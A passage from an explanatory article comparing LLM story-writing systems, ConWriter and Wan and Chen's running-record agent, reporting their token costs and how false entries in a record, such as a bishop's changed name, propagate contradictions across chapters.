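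Checking every scene made ConWriter use about eight times as many tokens as direct writing with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 13 times as many with GPT-5.4-nano, in a sample of five stories. ConWriter was also unreliable with GPT-5 in stories of 6,000 words or more. After repeated corrections, GPT-5 sometimes left the reported errors in place, or fixed them but no longer met the required length.

### When the record is wrong

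A running record keeps false entries as well as true ones. In one of Wan and Chen's stories, a priest's superior is Bishop Armitage in the first chapter and Bishop Haldane from the fifth chapter on. The agent recorded the new name, the prompts for later chapters included it, and Armitage never appears again. The judge reported 15 contradictions in this story, compared with six in the version written from a rolling summary.

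Wan and Chen's agent does not automatically compare a new entry with the earlier text. The model can search old chapters and correct them, but it used the correction tool only 0.1 to 2.3 times per story on average. Wan and Chen propose checking each new entry against the chapters before saving it.

ConWriter's checks should catch some of these mistakes, because a scene that renames the bishop conflicts with the name already in the record. But if a wrong name gets into the record, the same checks could reject a later scene that uses the right one.

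Neither study tested factual reports, where a record might stop a figure from changing between sections. But a record alone would not expose the conflict in the market report, because the system could store the three figures as separate entries and repeat them all accurately.
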